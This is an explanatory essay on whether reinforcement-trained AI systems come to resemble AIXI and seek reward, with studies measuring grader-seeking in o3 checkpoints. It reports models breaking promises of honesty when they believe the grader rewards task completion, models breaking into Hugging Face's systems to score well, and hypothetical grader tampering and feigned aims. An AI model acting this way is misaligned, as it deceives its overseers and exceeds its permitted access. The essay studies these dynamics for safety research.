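$$\arg\max_a\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^{\pi_i}(h,a)$$

The value of an action under each model is calculated as if the agent would then follow the policy for that model, even if it has not learned that the model is right. The vote therefore doesn't count the benefit of an experiment that would show which model to trust. AIXI avoids this problem by making one plan for all its hypotheses together.

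Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* still used the 2011 program as the baseline for AIQI. In biased rock-paper-scissors, their settings made the program choose about 95 per cent of its moves at random even at step 5,000, when its learning period ended. The first half of that run was therefore mostly random play and is poor evidence of how well the program plans.

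## Whether trained AI systems come to act like AIXI

Developers of today's leading AI systems train a large neural network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make the answers and actions that earn reward more likely. They don't build these systems from the AIXI equation. In July 2026 a new safety organisation, AIXI Labs, said it believes such systems are nevertheless heading towards AIXI. It expects long-horizon agents that keep learning from reward as they work to approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful.

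The founders say this claim still needs to be made rigorous. They are unsure what route the agents would take and how closely they would match the ideal. They also list some questions that the theory leaves open:

- How should one model an embedded agent that reasons about itself while it improves?
- How do limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses?
- How do ideal predictors deal with the universal prior's missing probability?
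- Is there a better predictor than Solomonoff's that a program could still approximate in the limit?

### What "some version of AIXI" rules out

A reader of the announcement found it plausible, as a theoretical claim, that one can define a sequence of ever stronger agents that converges to something like AIXI. But the reader saw little reason to believe the practical claim that AI systems trained by popular methods will converge to it.

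The theoretical claim is close to a theorem, since Leike and Hutter showed that a program with unlimited time can approximate AIXI's choices with a shrinking loss. The practical claim is hard to state precisely, because a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any rewarding routine. A system that settled into such a routine could therefore count as having converged to "some version of AIXI". The claim rules something out only if it specifies which hypotheses are simple for a trained network, so the founders' question about model size and simplicity is the most important of the four.

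*From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI more cautiously, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI is the upper limit by definition if intelligence is measured by average reward under AIXI's own prior. But discounting gives distant rewards little weight in this measure, so two systems can both come close to the limit and later behave very differently.

More computing power would not bring a brute-force search much closer to the limit either. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply it by $10^{10}$, or about $2^{33}$. An algorithm that tries every candidate program, as AIXItl does, could then consider programs 33 bits longer, which is about four characters of text. An exhaustive expectimax search with two actions and two percepts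 could look 16 steps further ahead. If trained systems approach AIXI, they must do so through learned shortcuts, as AIXI Labs expects.

Cole Wyeth, one of the lab's researchers, provisionally takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This could be true even if no trained system ever converges to AIXI.

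### Prediction without action

The comparison with AIXI works best for prediction. Suppose someone draws sequences $x$ from a mixture $\xi$ and trains a network to give them high probability. If the network assigns probability $p(x)$, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[-\log p(x)\right] = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,p)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the sequences are, and training cannot change it. The second term is zero only if $p$ equals $\xi$. A network that minimises this loss therefore learns to predict as the mixture does, without listing hypotheses or updating their weights by Bayes' rule.

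In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the output of random programs, which they ran on a universal machine with limited time and memory. Larger networks generally predicted better, and some of what the networks learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. This is early evidence that ordinary training can produce something like Solomonoff's predictor. It covers only prediction, because the networks chose no actions and received no reward. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor to see how close the networks came. Random programs are also a very different source of data from the internet text used to train language models.

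*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, March 2026) compares whole AI systems with AIXI, which consists of a predictive model, a planner and a reward signal. Wyeth thinks pretrained networks are fairly close to being predictive models whose inner workings are hidden, and the later stage of training does use rewards. But he grants that this stage produces a policy with no explicit planning, so researchers have no separate planner to inspect or adjust. Such a policy might still plan, if planning is a pattern in behaviour, but safety methods designed for AIXI's separate parts may not apply to it. Wyeth hopes that future methods will expose a predictive model and tie the system to an explicit reward. This is an engineering goal rather than a forecast about current training.

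### Does reward become the aim?

AIXI maximises reward by definition. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a trained system need not. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network takes action $a$ after history $h$, receives reward $R$, and the training algorithm changes its parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

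where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever produced the action. The rule doesn't require the network to have any concept of reward, let alone to want it.

The rule also reinforces only actions the network has taken. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 and tampering with the grader would earn 1, but the network tampers only once in a million tries. In a training run of 100,000 tries, the chance that it ever tampers is about one in ten. If it never does, nothing reinforces tampering directly, although reinforcing similar behaviour might make it more likely. AIXI can consider tampering before anyone has tried it, and under many priors it would test the idea.

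*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, which is unintended behaviour that earns high reward, from reward-seeking, in which a system reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. Its example of hacking without seeking is a well-known game-playing boat that learned to spin in circles because this scored points, though its designers had not intended it to. The boat was not seeking reward because it had no concept of reward. A system can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it decides against faking a test result because a grader would probably notice.

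In a long reply under his own essay, Wyeth took up Turner's objection. He accepted that present systems don't receive rewards while people use them. But developers want systems to learn during tasks that last weeks, and Wyeth expects them to receive frequent updates based on reward, perhaps with the rewards shown to the system directly. That would look much more like AIXI's stream of percepts. He then described three ways in which a system trained like this might still end up pursuing something else:

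1. The link between reward and learning changes after training, so whatever the system had learned to optimise no longer makes sense.
2. The system becomes capable enough to reflect on itself and stops caring about reward, perhaps while pretending otherwise.
3. The system only ever pursued a proxy that happened to match reward, until circumstances changed.

Wyeth has become less worried about self-reflection and proxies. Training rewards a system across a very wide range of tasks, and he argues that a network that generalises well should eventually generalise somewhat as AIXI does. He doubts that a new year or a new president would change the system's aim without also ruining its abilities.

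However, an agent can become competent without acquiring the aim its trainers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that learned to run to the right when its trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran and jumped competently but missed the coin. Wyeth could answer that the coin was always in the same place during training, and that training on many tasks would remove such coincidences. His argument therefore depends on how varied the training is, and it cannot rule out a proxy that matches reward in every task the developers use.

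### Reward as a signal of what people want

The reader who separated the two convergence claims also objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI is defined as maximising reward, but a developer uses reward as a signal to produce some desired behaviour. A powerful agent is useful to the developer only if the signal produces that behaviour.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for tidying, but the button sticks whenever the robot leans on it. AIXI learns that leaning on the button earns reward, so it does so. The reader would prefer to model the problem as an assistance game, in which the agent tries to satisfy a person whose wishes it has to infer. If that agent understands the fault, it would not treat the extra presses as evidence of what the person wants. The reader doubts that knowing about the hardware must undermine this inference, since people know that their senses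 are physical and still learn what others want.

The objection is partly a forecast of what developers will do. They now mostly train models in short, separate episodes, which are easier to judge, and with a fairly secure reward channel. The reader expects developers to lengthen the horizon only if the reward signal keeps working. If so, the training that AIXI Labs describes may never become common.

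The lab's claim still stands as a conditional, because an agent that does learn from reward over a long horizon may come to resemble AIXI. Members of the lab seem to accept that developers have a choice. In the same discussion, they wrote that they would not encourage reinforcement training that makes language models more like AIXI and, if anything, would argue against it. Nobody in the discussion offered the more demanding demonstration the reader asked for, a series of agents that get better at assistance games until one suddenly ignores what the signal is meant to convey, as AIXI does.

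### One agent or a coalition

Richard Ngo questions whether a single objective is the right starting point. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), he proposed understanding an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that have their own goals and must find ways to cooperate.

A coalition can still act like a single maximiser. If one part's goal always counts twice as much as the other's, the whole will maximise the weighted sum. But if the balance of power changes with the situation, no fixed sum explains all of its choices. Højmark and colleagues allow for something similar when they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting. A model might rely on habits that please users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when it writes code. Such a model fits Ngo's description more easily than AIXI's, though a single agent with different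 beliefs about the two settings could behave the same way.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a way to test whether a trained model pursues its grader's approval. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal this if the grader rewards what the developer wants, so they changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much the models' behaviour changed.

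They did not put these beliefs in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test. Instead, they trained copies of a model on invented articles, memos and manuals. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. For a second copy, the preferences were the other way round. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority does not, the basic measure is

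$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive result means the model follows the grader more than the other authority. The two must conflict because, in early trials with only one authority, models inferred that others would share its preference. A model that wanted to please users could therefore look like one that wanted to please the grader.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They then applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader tended to grow as training continued. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

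In one test, a model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

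The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier copy and multiplied them by 68 in the late copy. The late copy already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading any documents, so most of the difference came from its becoming honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

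These results show that in one large training run, behaviour came to depend more and more on beliefs about what earns reward. They don't refute Turner's point that training a system on reward need not make reward its aim. Unlike the spinning boat, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 has internal representations of its grader, according to research by Anthropic that Højmark and colleagues also cite. The research also found that suppressing these representations changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training.

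The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One test on another model cannot overturn the o3 results, but it counts against Meinke's claim that models have by now quite generally become reward-seeking.

AIXI would pass the test too, since its actions depend on its beliefs about reward. But a model that follows the rule "do what the grader probably likes" without looking further ahead would also pass. Keeping or breaking the promise is a single choice, and the experiment did not vary how much later reward depended on it. To test for AIXI-like planning, experimenters could vary the number of graded tasks remaining and check whether the model gives up immediate reward exactly when doing so increases its total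 reward, as AIXI does with the two levers. The definition also covers models that please the grader only to protect some other goal, whereas AIXI has no other goal.

Meinke's example involving the AI platform Hugging Face comes closer to planning. Models broke into the platform's systems, which Meinke attributes to their pursuit of a high score, since training had surely never rewarded such a break-in. Finding a new and elaborate way to reach a familiar goal is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than choosing a coding style. Still, finding a way to score well on the present task requires far less than comparing plans over one's whole future, as AIXI does.

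### Which habits training selects

If reward-seeking does spread during training, something must favour it over simpler habits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads in a population. Suppose each training step raises or lowers the probability of an action in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average. The average level $\bar T$ of a trait then changes by

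$$\Delta\bar T = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the covariance measures how closely the trait goes with reward. For a trait that is simply present or absent, with share $p$, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward. If actions with the trait earn 0.2 more, the covariance is 0.05 when half of all actions have it and 0.002 when one in a hundred does. When none do, it is zero, so training cannot select the trait however useful it would be.

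*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this in a small artificial policy. The reward was the same in every run and never depended on the trait, but how the trait's frequency changed during training varied with how common it was at the start and how strongly it was associated with good actions. A trait can therefore spread because it accompanies success, even if it doesn't contribute to it. A system could acquire an aim in the same way, which supports Turner's doubts.

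Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on language models in several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training with a fixed amount of computation favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

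A simple calculation shows why. Suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward in it. Reward-seeking earns reward in every environment but starts with a thousandth of the weight of a habit that works in only one. If all 20 rounds use that environment, both weights double 20 times and the habit still has a thousand times the weight of reward-seeking. If the rounds are split evenly between two environments, each with its own habit, the weight of reward-seeking doubles 20 times and that of each habit only 10, so they end up about equal. With four environments, each habit's weight doubles only 5 times, and reward-seeking ends up with about 33 times the weight of any one habit.

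*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In the model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start. The boundary between where it does and doesn't dominate is roughly a straight line when its initial probability and the diversity of training are plotted on logarithmic scales. This supports Wyeth's expectation that broad training favours the pursuit of reward, but a toy model can't show whether real training is diverse enough.

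Selection of this kind also works differently from AIXI's choice among plans, because it can only strengthen behavior the network already shows at least occasionally. Van der Weij and colleagues explain why a strategy becomes common, but not how the network carries it out. A reward-seeking network might compare long plans, or it might only guess what the grader will reward. Both strategies would spread equally fast in any set of tasks where they earned the same reward.
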